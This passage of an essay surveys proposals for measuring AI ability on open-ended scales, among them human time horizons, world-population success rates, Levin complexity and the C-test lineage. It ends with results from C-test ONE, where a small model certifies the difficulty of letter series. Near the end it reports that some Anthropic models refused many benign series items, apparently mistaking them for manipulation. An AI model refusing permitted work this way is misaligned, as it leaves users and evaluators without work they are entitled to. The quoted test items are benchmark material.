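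The scale can also reach infinity too early, because there may be a limit to what people can do even with unlimited time. Kwa and colleagues mention that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, could technically have an infinite time horizon. If a system solves 90% of tasks however long they take people, its success curve never falls to 50%, so its horizon is infinite. A second system might do all the same tasks and many that no human could ever do, but its horizon would also be infinite, so the scale couldn't show that it was more capable.

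### Levels based on how many people would succeed

Romero and colleagues use human success rates instead of human time. They start from the demand levels of Zhou and colleagues, which were meant to reflect how many people can solve an item, and try to find out how many people actually could. If a share $p$ of the world's population would solve an item, its level is

$$L = -\log_B p$$

The base $B$ is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If $B$ is 10, an item that 10% of people can solve is at level 1, one that 1% can solve is at level 2, and one that 1 in 100,000 can solve is at level 5.

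Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues took results from five existing sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for younger pupils
- ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults
- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions for language models that 189 people in the US and UK also answered

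They then asked language models to convert each success rate into a worldwide one. For example, 19% of the PISA pupils solved a question about calculating a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The model received the question, this figure and a description of the pupils, and had to estimate how many people worldwide would succeed, taking into account age, schooling, health and how much adults forget after leaving school.

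To check this method, Romero and colleagues gave the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true rates was above 0.92. On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 percentage points, and the correlations were between 0.5 and 0.7.

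The language models may not have helped at all on TIMSS. Simply using the subgroup's own success rate as the estimate gave an average error of 13 points and an average correlation of 0.83, though the comparison is rough because Romero and colleagues averaged the two sets of results differently. But on ICAR, the best language model reduced the error from this simple method's 7 points to 3.

The TIMSS results also varied between countries. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where the language models could barely predict which questions would be harder. This is a serious problem for a scale based on the world's population, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

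Romero and colleagues next compared the estimated world success rates with the demand levels that a language model had assigned using the rubrics. For each ability, they kept the items that demanded no other ability at a higher level, averaged the items' difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the base. If the rubrics were spaced as Zhou and colleagues intended, every base would be 10, but the estimates ranged from about 1.3 to 32.

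| Ability or demand | Base $B$: how much rarer success becomes per level | Level that one person in 8 billion would reach (arithmetic from the formula) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 8.0 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 12 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 41 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 49 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 99 |

Going from level 1 to level 5 makes success about a million times rarer for Volume but only about seven times rarer for comprehension. The same level on two rubrics can therefore represent very different degrees of difficulty, and a model's profile of 18 abilities may look uneven partly because the levels are spaced differently. After adjusting for the different bases, Romero and colleagues conclude that, compared with humans, current AI models are further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

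The individual bases are much less certain than this general point. Few items had high demand levels, and for mind modelling the fitted line sloped the wrong way, as if higher-level items were easier. A base close to 1 may mean the test items were too easy to reveal a difference, or that the rubric doesn't track what people find hard.

### Running out of people

A scale with a base of 10, like Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb, runs out of people just below level 10, since one person in 8 billion corresponds to level 9.9. The last column of the table shows the same limit for the recalibrated bases. The very high values at the bottom show how strongly the end of the scale depends on a base estimated from fairly easy items. They don't describe real tasks, since the items only went up to level 5.

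Evaluators would run out of testable people much earlier. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one person who can solve a level 5 item, they would need to test about 300,000 people chosen at random, which is fewer than the 400,000 to 450,000 pupils PISA tested. They would need 30 million people for level 7 and 3 billion for level 9. Targeted searches for experts could find solvers much faster, but evaluators would need further assumptions to estimate how rare those solvers are.

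Besides horsepower, Romero and colleagues give the example of a unit of length based on the average human foot, which can measure other objects too. This works for length because we can lay a ruler end to end as often as we like, and so measure a wall much longer than any foot. Nobody has a similar procedure for combining two level 5 items into one of level 10. We could imagine a larger human population, in which level 12 items are those that one person in a trillion would solve, but we would have to assume how ability is distributed among people who don't exist.

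Percentile scales have a lower ceiling. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI for systems that outperform 50%, 90% or 99% of skilled adults, with a final level for outperforming everyone. Every system that beats the best human reaches that final level, however large its lead. A base-10 logarithmic scale puts beating 90% of a group at level 1 and beating 99% at level 2, which leaves further levels for the rarest abilities.

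### Why keep people in the scale?

Most readers know what two hours of work means, but few know what an ECI of 150 means. Employers can also convert human time into money. At $50 an hour, an eight-hour task is worth about $400 of labour, which they can compare with the price of running a model. Romero and colleagues consider comparisons with people essential for policymakers judging which jobs AI could automate and what risks it poses.

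There is some evidence that how hard a task is for people helps predict how hard it is for AI. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates across models. An evaluator can also keep the human reference fixed by reusing old timings, which makes it a stable unit, like horsepower, for tasks that people can do.

But horizons measured in human working time are less closely connected to real work than they seem. METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, because AI is much better at some kinds of work than others. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and forecasts based on it greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks AI can complete. He relies partly on company data like those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which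 estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. At those rates, the horizon looks far shorter than a work week.

Some of the gap may come from using different people as the reference. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the company's code, an outside contractor would need much longer. If contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, as in METR's experiment, a three-hour task at OpenAI would take them 15 to 54 hours. That ratio comes from a handful of issues in one software project, so it can't settle the dispute, but it shows that an hour can represent very different amounts of work for two evaluators. The type of work also matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those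 that involved writing code for running finished models.

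## Defining difficulty by the computation needed to find the answer

How much work gets done in an hour depends on who does it, but a program takes the same number of steps on a given machine no matter who runs it. Since the late 1990s, some researchers have therefore tried to define an item's difficulty by the computation needed to find its answer. They build on algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

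Compare two strings of 1,000 characters. The first consists of "10" repeated 500 times, so a program only needs an instruction to print "10" 500 times. The second records 1,000 coin flips, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than one that contains the whole list. The length of the shortest program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov:

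$$K_U(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \ell(p)$$

Here $x$ is the string, $p$ is a program that prints it, $\ell(p)$ is that program's length in bits, and $U$ is the reference machine, the fixed computer that runs the programs. Each bit is 0 or 1, so there are about a million strings of 20 bits.

Program length alone is a poor measure of difficulty because it ignores running time. A very short program can find the prime factors of any number by trying one divisor after another. Judged only by program length, factoring a number with hundreds of digits would be easy, even though this program might take billions of years to do it.

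### From program length to search effort

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both length and time. An item's Levin complexity, or Kt, is

$$Kt_U(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \{\ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p)\}$$

where $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps the program runs. The logarithm is the number of doublings from one step, so 1,024 steps add 10 bits.

This sum measures how long a solver with no knowledge or ideas would have to search. It can only try programs until one gives the right answer. It can't wait for each program to finish before starting the next, because some programs never stop and no general method can identify them all in advance. Levin's *universal search* therefore runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more of the computing time. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a fraction $1/2^{\ell}$ of the total, so if it needs $\tau$ steps, it finishes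 once the whole search has taken $2^{\ell} \times \tau$ steps. The logarithm of that number is $\ell + \log_2 \tau$, and the program with the lowest value is the first to produce the answer. Kt is therefore the logarithm of the search time, ignoring the time needed to check answers and switch between programs.

Suppose a 20-bit program produces the answer in 1,024 steps. The search gives it about a millionth of the computing time, so the search takes 1,048,576 × 1,024 steps, or about a billion. The program's value is 20 + 10 = 30 bits, and 2<sup>30</sup> is the same number of steps. A 12-bit program that needs a million steps has a value of about 32 bits, so the search would find the 20-bit program first, even though it is longer.

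Each additional bit doubles the search, anywhere on the scale. A computer that runs a billion billion steps per second would reach about 85 bits in a year of blind search, and one twice as fast would reach 86. The unit doesn't depend on anyone's test results, and the scale has no highest value. But Kt is an upper limit on the effort a good solver needs, because a solver that recognises the kind of pattern in an item can skip nearly all of the search.

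### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado turned this idea into a test in 1998, and Hernández-Orallo developed it further in 2000. The C-test (C for "comprehension") uses letter series like those in IQ tests, but bases the difficulty of each series on its Kt. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) gives some examples. The series a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9 and continues with m, because each letter is three after the last. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a Kt of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a series running backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and another running forwards in steps of two (a, c, e, g).

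The C-test only uses a letter series if no other pattern of similar complexity continues it differently. Hernández-Orallo gives the example a, b, b, c, c. If the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If a appears once and every later letter twice, the next letter is d. Both rules are about equally simple, so the test rejects the series. The description of the pattern must also be shorter than a plain list of the letters, which excludes random series because they have no pattern to find.

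To establish the difficulty and rule out rivals, the examiner went through the programs of a very simple computer in order. This gives reliable values for easy series, but the examiner's work also doubles with each additional bit. An examiner searching blindly therefore can't certify items much harder than a blind solver could solve with the same computing power, so the test still has a ceiling, set by the examiner's computing power.

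People's results on the C-test correlated highly with those on a conventional IQ test. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) called it the only formal definition of intelligence they knew of that had produced a usable test. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report that specialised programs scored reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and they concluded that the C-test might capture only part of intelligence. By the formula, a Kt of 12 corresponds to about 4,000 steps of blind search, which is trivial for a computer.

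### Averaging over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter's main objection to the C-test was that the examinee only watches a series and predicts it, whereas success in the real world also requires choosing actions. Their own proposal, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), started from experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, which they formalised as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment might be a maze or a game. The agent, meaning the person or system under test, acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. Its universal intelligence is

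$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a program can compute, $\mu$ is one of them, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with each additional bit of its complexity, $K(\mu)$. The weights can't all be equal because the sum has infinitely many terms, and Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations.

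This weighting can favour agents that do well only at simple tasks. Suppose one environment has a complexity of 2 bits, another has 10, and the highest reward in each is 1. An agent that gets 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one adds 0.25 to its score. An agent that gets 0.9 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one adds only 0.226, even though only it can handle the complex environment. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues object that most of the measure comes from extremely simple patterns. The score also has a maximum, reached by AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can fully implement.

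Nobody can run infinitely many environments, so a real test needs an approximation. Legg and Joel Veness published one in 2013, and Hernández-Orallo counts it as an interactive variant of the C-test. Leike and Hutter write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a test designer can choose the weights symmetrically, as Legg and Veness did, so that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half.

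Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a test that gives more weight to complex environments and adapts their difficulty to the examinee. It uses only environments where actions affect rewards, because every agent does equally well when rewards are random, however complex the environment is. They wanted the test to work for any present or future system, including animals, at any level of ability.

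Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also used algorithmic information theory but objected to measuring skill alone, because developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can infer that the person is good at learning, but we can't infer this about a chess program, which may be able to do nothing else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

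The same paper introduced the first ARC puzzles, which require only knowledge close to what humans are born with. Hernández-Orallo points out that these tests don't use Chollet's mathematics in practice. People designed most of the puzzles by hand, and human performance sets their difficulty. This suits Chollet's aim of measuring a human-like form of intelligence and comparing machines with people. But it makes the scale depend on human performance, which is also why ARC-AGI-3 scores stop at human efficiency.

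### Scoring the shortest program a model can write

Two recent tests again use program length, asking models to explain a sequence by writing a program that produces it. A team led by Hector Zenil developed SuperARC to avoid what King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) calls the human-focused assumptions of other tests. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* reports that the team tested leading language models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and published the results in *Nature Communications*. According to Hernández-Orallo, the main finding was that the models failed to find patterns and, when asked for the rule behind a sequence, mostly produced the equivalent of "print the sequence".

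He considers this unsurprising, given the items. SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and doesn't rule out rival continuations. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 continues with 1 if "010" repeats and with 0 if the runs of zeros keep getting longer. For a short binary sequence, a program that just prints it may also be the right answer, because ten coin flips contain only ten bits and a program that describes a rule will usually be longer than that. Hernández-Orallo has a competing test, but these objections concern the design of the items and don't depend on his own results. One advantage of binary sequences is that having read a lot helps a system little in solving them.

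*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses recorded speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA, all converted to numbers, together with artificial sequences that follow known rules. A model must write the shortest program that reproduces a sequence exactly. In one example, 74 numbers take 592 bits to store, but they include stretches that rise in equal steps, such as 110, 113, 116. A program that describes those stretches and lists the rest takes 320 bits. A computer can check the output and measure the program's length, so the test needs no human judge.

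The table shows results for natural sequences of 128 numbers and artificial sequences with an average length of about 76. The last column gives the size of correct programs divided by the size of the same data when compressed with gzip, a standard compression program. The natural-data averages cover three audio formats, text and DNA.

| Model | Correct programs, natural data | Correct programs, artificial data | Size relative to gzip, artificial data |
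|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 22% | 33% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 45% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-8B, trained on artificial sequences | 0.1% or less | 92.5% | 0.56 |

Even the correct programs rarely captured a pattern. Yoran and colleagues examined 25 correct programs from Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o for each type of data, and over 95% of those for natural data just repeated the input in some form. SeqCoder found real patterns but couldn't transfer this skill to natural data. These models are from 2024, so the results indicate little about current ones.

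Every sequence has a shortest program, and a model that finds it can't improve further. Two very strong models could therefore both reach this limit on every item and get identical scores, even if nobody could prove that they had reached it. Yoran and colleagues argue that such a benchmark "by definition cannot saturate", because no general method can find the shortest program, but they would then have to use longer sequences to separate the two models. Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy on one audio format did fall from 47% to 14% when the length rose from 16 to 128 numbers. However, longer sequences also give a model more chances to make careless mistakes, and in many of the errors a model repeated a number too few or too many times. Length can therefore be mistaken for difficulty, as with Zhou and colleagues' bundles of additions.

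The test also limits programs to five seconds but otherwise ignores running time, so it approximates Kolmogorov complexity rather than Kt. A model gets no extra credit for finding a faster program of the same length.

### Counting failures before the first success

*Intelligence Test* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures the search that the examinee itself needs by counting its failed attempts before it gets the right answer. Kt measures the computation needed for a blind search through programs, whereas this count shows how much better the examinee is than blind guessing.

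They distinguish three levels by how the number of failures before a success varies across items. At the lowest level, "Limited", both the average and the variance are infinite. At "Capable", the average is finite but the variance is infinite, and at "Autonomous", both are finite. The average can be infinite even if the system eventually solves every item. For example, if the share of unsolved items falls to a tenth whenever we allow ten times as many attempts, the rare items that need very many attempts make the average infinite. If the share falls to about a thirtieth each time, the average is finite but the variance is still infinite. If it falls to a thousandth, both are finite.

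Current systems reached the top level on recognising handwritten digits but were mostly at the lowest level in vision, search, recommendation and language. Zhan and colleagues extrapolated from how failure counts fell with model size and projected that general language tasks would require 10<sup>26</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 70 years of hardware progress. Their projection assumes that the trend continues over an enormous range and that developers find no better way to improve models than making them larger.

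The levels don't refer to human performance, but they depend on whether the average number of failures is infinite. A finite number of attempts can't show this, so researchers have to extrapolate from the failures they have seen. If the definition is applied literally, a single item with a wrong answer key makes the average infinite and puts even a perfect solver at the lowest level. The method also has a ceiling on any fixed set of items, because it can't distinguish between systems that always succeed at the first attempt.

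### No program can calculate the shortest length

Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. We could build it into another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That second program would need only slightly more than 10,000 bits. But it prints the string, so the string's complexity can't be above a million bits. This contradiction means no such program exists.

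This argument rules out a general method for finding exact values. Examiners can still find upper limits, because an answer's complexity is no greater than the length of any program that produces it. Kt, in principle, can be computed exactly. A program that lists the answer sets an upper limit on Kt, and only finitely many combinations of program length and running time lie below that limit, so a computer can try them all. For an item of 100 bits, however, this would take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, or 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

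Examiners can therefore know the exact Kt of easy items but usually only an upper limit for hard ones, so any error overstates the difficulty of the hard items. An examiner might build an item from a 100-bit program without noticing that a 40-bit one gives the same answer. A system that finds the shorter program would then appear far more able than it is. An open-ended scale is still possible, but its values are least reliable at the top, where it is supposed to replace comparisons with people.

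### How much depends on the reference machine

Every program is written for some machine, and a string that needs a long program on one may need a short one on another. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. To run a program for machine $V$ on machine $U$, we can put an interpreter in front of it, a program that makes $U$ behave like $V$. The interpreter has a fixed length whatever string we want to print, so

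$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c(U,V)$$

where the constant $c$ covers translation in both directions. If it is 1,000 bits, two machines differ by at most 0.1% on a string with a complexity of a million bits. But for a series with a complexity of 12 bits on one machine, the theorem only guarantees that its complexity on the other is no more than 1,012. The two machines are certain to agree on which of two items is more complex only if one of them rates the items more than 2,000 bits apart. For items as short as those in the C-test, the theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee.

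Legg and Hutter note that Kt also requires the machines to simulate each other in linear time, which means that the simulation takes at most a fixed multiple of the original number of steps. Taking eight times as many steps adds 3 bits to Kt, on top of the interpreter's length. If the simulation squares the number of steps instead, a program of 2<sup>40</sup> steps becomes one of 2<sup>80</sup>, which adds 40 bits. The difference then grows with the running time, so no constant covers all items.

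The choice of language also affects real scores. Yoran and colleagues measured the length of ordinary models' Python programs after compressing them with gzip, but measured SeqCoder's programs using a code designed for its own simple language. They attribute part of ordinary models' poor scores to gzip, which is not well suited to Python. Some of the gap between 1.65 and 0.56 in the table may therefore come from the difference in how bits were counted.

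Leike and Hutter proved that the problem is much worse for universal intelligence. The reference machine determines how much weight each environment gets, and the only restriction is that every computable environment must get some. They describe an environment where an agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight, any agent that chooses the rewarded action scores above 0.999 and any agent that chooses the other scores below 0.001, so an agent's other abilities hardly affect its score.

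Similar constructions show that AIXI, which has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. Conversely, any agent that a computer can implement, even one that always does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. These machines give heavy weight to environments where an agent gets zero reward forever once it departs from a chosen behaviour.

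One remedy is to allow only machines that a short interpreter can translate into a standard one. This may exclude some very contrived machines, but someone still has to choose the standard, and short interpreters don't guarantee harmless weights. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the bad machine can imitate the good one with as few as 10 additional bits if the good machine's weights shrink to about a thousandth of their original size. They also discuss Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine mathematically by averaging over how easily all machines simulate one another, which failed because that average doesn't exist.

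These results refute the claim that universal intelligence is one objective number for each agent. Prediction is less affected, because a system predicting a sequence sees each next symbol whatever it guessed. It can therefore recover from bad initial assumptions, and changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. By contrast, an agent may never try an action it expects to be disastrous, so it may never discover its mistake. Leike and Hutter built their machines to produce extreme scores, so their results don't show that ordinary machines give such different scores.

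A scale that depends on the choice of machine isn't necessarily population-referenced. Once the examiners have fixed the machine, an item's Kt is the same whoever takes the test, so the scale can still be absolute in the sense used here. But Thomson's objection to relying on one particular substance also applies to relying on one reference machine. Regnault's gases gave similar temperature readings, whereas the invariance theorem allows two machines to give completely different results for short items.

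Difficulty measured on a very simple machine may also not match what real examinees find hard. The series O, T, T, F, F, S, S continues with E for anyone who notices the initials of the English number words, but a program for a minimal computer has to spell those words out. Legg and Hutter suggested measuring complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia. C-test ONE, Hernández-Orallo's new version of his test, similarly uses a language model as the reference machine.

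## C-test ONE, a test scored in bits

Hernández-Orallo, who also co-wrote the study behind the ADeLe rubrics, chose a small language model as the reference machine for C-test ONE. A program is now a short instruction in English, and running it means giving it to the model. The model can already reproduce lists such as the days of the week, so a program only has to name them. Hernández-Orallo claims that a weak model can be used this way to certify questions that much stronger systems fail, and to determine their difficulty before anyone has solved them.

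### The price of a prompt

The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that fits on one inexpensive graphics card. Its weights stay fixed and it always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same prompt gives the same answer every time.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. The cost of a whole prompt is the sum over its tokens:

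$$c_M(p \mid x) = -\sum_{i} \log_2 P_M(p_i \mid x,\, p_1 \dots p_{i-1})$$

Here $M$ is the reference machine, $x$ is the part of the series that the examinee sees, and $p_i$ is the $i$-th token of the prompt $p$. If all of the roughly 100,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary were equally likely, each would take about 17 bits. Ordinary wording takes much fewer bits, and words that the series already suggests take fewer still. If a prompt takes 30 bits, the model would write exactly that prompt about once in a billion tries when sampling tokens from its own probabilities.

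The difficulty of an item is then its conditional Levin complexity:

$$Kt_M(y \mid x) = \min_p \{\,c_M(p \mid x) + \log_2 \tau_M(p,x) \;:\; M(p,x) = y\,\}$$

where $y$ is the correct continuation and $\tau$ is the number of tokens the machine uses to produce it. "Conditional" means that the prompt only has to supply what the visible terms don't already show. If the machine can continue a series such as 1, 2, 3 without help, the prompt is empty and costs nothing, so only the time counts. The easiest items have difficulties of 8 to 13 bits for this reason.

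### One series from invention to exam

Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents the series. The rules are built from *retrieval*, recalling a known list, and *transformation*, changing it, such as by reversing words or adding digits. For one item, the software specified three retrievals, no transformation and the theme of Michelin stars. Gemini wrote a rule that alternates between Michelin star levels, basic tastes and days of the week. The series begins 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. Inventing the item also supplies the answer, as with the product of two primes.

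The first check is whether the rule is clear. A fresh copy of Gemini, given only the rule, wrote out the series repeatedly and produced the same 70 terms each time, so the item was valid.

The second check looks for rival rules, which fit the visible terms but continue differently. Gemini wrote several, and the software added three mechanical ones: start again from the first term, repeat the last term, or continue with a constant. The shortest description of the true rule was 131.5 bits long. A rival blocks the item if its description is at most 20.6 bits longer, which is the length of the shortest exception clause ("except ..."). Without this limit, anyone could turn the true rule into a rival by adding an exception.

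With five terms visible, the three mechanical rivals each took between 136 and 148 bits to state, few enough to block the item. With 13 terms visible, they had more to spell out and took at least 165 bits, and no other rival took fewer. Hernández-Orallo calls an item that passes this check unquestionable. The check counts bits without giving a model the visible series, because a model that can see the series could state "repeat the list" in almost no bits.

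In the third check, certification, Qwen3-14B received the 13 terms, which end with "bitter, thursday, 2 stars", and had to produce the next 20 using a hint.

| Hint | Cost in bits | Tokens used | Correct terms out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,820 | 0 |
| basic tastes | 30.8 | 3,723 | 0 |
| 5 basic tastes | 31.6 | 1,184 | 20 |

The series had shown only four tastes, so Qwen3-14B went back to sweet until the hint mentioned a fifth taste, which is umami. The base-2 logarithm of 1,184 is 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits.

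Finally, twelve models were given the same 13 terms and had three attempts each to produce the next five. An attempt passed only if all five terms were right, and 14 of the 36 passed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed every time. The most common wrong answer was the one Qwen3-14B had given without a hint.

It is debatable whether that answer is wrong. People long counted four basic tastes, and someone who still does would also describe the series as alternating between stars, tastes and days. Gemini had proposed a rival with the four classic Western tastes, but its wording took too many bits to block the item. "Unquestionable" therefore only means that the search found no rival that took few enough bits on the reference machine.

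Hernández-Orallo checked the finished test and found three certified items with a simpler reading than the intended one. In one, the examinee sees the words of "Mary had a little lamb", each with a number. The intended rule then starts again with "Mary", but the models sensibly continued the nursery rhyme. The rivals written by Gemini did little to catch such cases. They blocked an item at 46 of the series lengths tested with Qwen3-14B, but a mechanical rival also blocked it at 45 of these. Hernández-Orallo kept the three flawed items and suggests that future versions use the reference machine's unaided continuation as a rival.

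### How the models did

Gemini produced 151 series, of which 107 were valid. The later checks depend on the reference machine, so Hernández-Orallo repeated them with two others, Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The last column gives the Spearman rank correlation between an item's difficulty and how often the twelve models solved it. It would be −1 if every harder item had a lower success rate.

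| Reference machine | Unquestionable items | Certified items | Hardest certified item, in bits | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | 380 | −0.79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | 187 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | 190 | −0.53 |

With Qwen3-14B, success falls from each band of difficulty to the next, for the six strongest models as well as for all twelve:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
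|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model here, falls to two thirds at 129 bits and to one third at 190, which puts its ability (the 50% point) at about 160 bits. By the same calculation, Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches about 87 bits and the small open model OLMo-2-7B about 9. Requesting more transformations made items much harder (correlation with success −0.60), while more retrievals hardly mattered (−0.16).

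Ten of the twelve models also have a value on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Pearson correlation between this value and their ability in bits, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the reference machine. This suggests that these odd series test something that also matters in ordinary benchmarks. But ten models is a small sample, and the 95% interval with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine runs from 0.53 to 0.97. The models also range from cheap, fast ones to some of the best of 2026, so many other tests would probably rank them in a similar order. Individual models lie up to 26 bits from the line, more than a third of the distance between Haiku and GPT-5.6 Sol.

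### Hard items from a weak examiner

A certified item at 201 bits shows how a weak model can correctly answer a question that a stronger one fails. Its rule starts with the numbers 1 and 3. At each step it prints the symbol of the element whose atomic number is the smaller of the two, then doubles that number, returning to the start of the periodic table after element 118. The atomic numbers begin 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, so the series looks like the periodic table until it skips boron.

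No hint helped Qwen3-14B continue this series, but when given the complete rule, it carried out the steps correctly, using 10,464 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to find the rule itself, failed all three times. It identified the doubling and the return to the start of the table but followed only one number. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were right on most attempts. Following a rule is much easier than discovering it, which lets a weak examiner test a stronger examinee.

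The evidence for the whole upper range is thinner. Hernández-Orallo says that GPT-5.6 Sol's "supra-intelligence window", where its fitted curve is below one third, runs from 190 to 380 bits, but only ten items fall in that range. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 27% of its attempts there correctly and solved two of the ten items on a majority of attempts. The 95% interval for the share of items solved runs from 3% to 56%, so the true rate could be well above one third. He acknowledges this and says that doubling the number of items would probably narrow the interval a lot. The results across models are more convincing. For seven of the ten items, none of the six strongest models succeeded on a majority of attempts. This supports the claim that a weak model can certify items that stronger ones mostly fail, but it doesn't show exactly where the window begins.

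Refusals complicate the results for Anthropic's models. At least one of them refused 22 of the 51 certified items at least once, including eight of the ten above 190 bits. Hernández-Orallo suspects that their safety filters mistake cryptic series for attempts to trick the model. He therefore used versions that pass a refused request to another Anthropic model. On the 71 unquestionable items, about two fifths of the replies listed under Claude Fable 5.1 probably came from the substitute, so the score isn't Fable's alone.

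He counted any remaining refusals as failures, along with replies that ran out of tokens. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens in 73 of its 213 attempts. When he instead treated the Anthropic models' missing answers as missing data, the overall correlation stayed at −0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol never refused or ran out of tokens, so neither problem explains its failures on the hardest items.

Some of the hardest items may be hard only because their rules are arbitrary. One 303-bit item pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers. To get each number, the rule multiplies the position in the series by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up its digits, adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the result if it is even. None of the 36 attempts succeeded. Seeing 60 terms shortens the description of this rule by only 12 bits, because a solver can infer almost nothing about the rule from the numbers.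 A system that solved such items would be extraordinarily good at guessing arbitrary rules, but it might not be better at science.

A related problem makes some items harder than their value suggests. Cryptographic functions have short names and are easy to compute, but their output looks random. A series made with one could have a low Kt even though no examinee could continue it. Hernández-Orallo replies that Qwen3-14B can't compute such functions without extra software, so these items never get certified. A more capable reference machine may remove that protection. He proposes treating it as a warning sign when an item has a low Kt that hardly falls once the visible terms are given. Four of the 51 items fit this pattern, but models solve three of those quite often. He doesn't want to delete items merely because every model fails them, since the difficulties would then depend on the tested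 population again.

### Bits compared with simply counting letters

The number of characters in Gemini's original rule is a much cruder measure than Kt, but it correlates with success almost as strongly (−0.68, compared with −0.79 for Kt). The number of bits needed to describe the whole series, with none of it given in advance, correlates at −0.69. When Hernández-Orallo repeatedly resampled the 51 items, he couldn't rule out that Kt's lead over this second measure was due to chance.

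The running time, which distinguishes Kt from Kolmogorov complexity, contributes very little. Without it, the correlation is −0.78. The longest run allowed, 12,000 tokens, adds 13.6 bits on a scale that goes up to 380, so the difficulty of all but the easiest items in this test is mostly the length of a description. Hernández-Orallo keeps the time term for theoretical reasons and because it may matter more in longer tasks, though even a million tokens would add only 20 bits.

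He has better replies to the objection about counting characters. On the harder half of the items, the success of the six strongest models correlates at −0.48 with Kt and at only −0.31 with the length of the rule. With Phi-4-reasoning as the reference machine, the gap is much larger, at −0.72 against −0.36 for all twelve models. A character count also depends on how wordy a particular rule is, and it doesn't show that a weak model can carry the rule out. The correlations support him to some extent, but the comparison on the harder half uses about 25 items.

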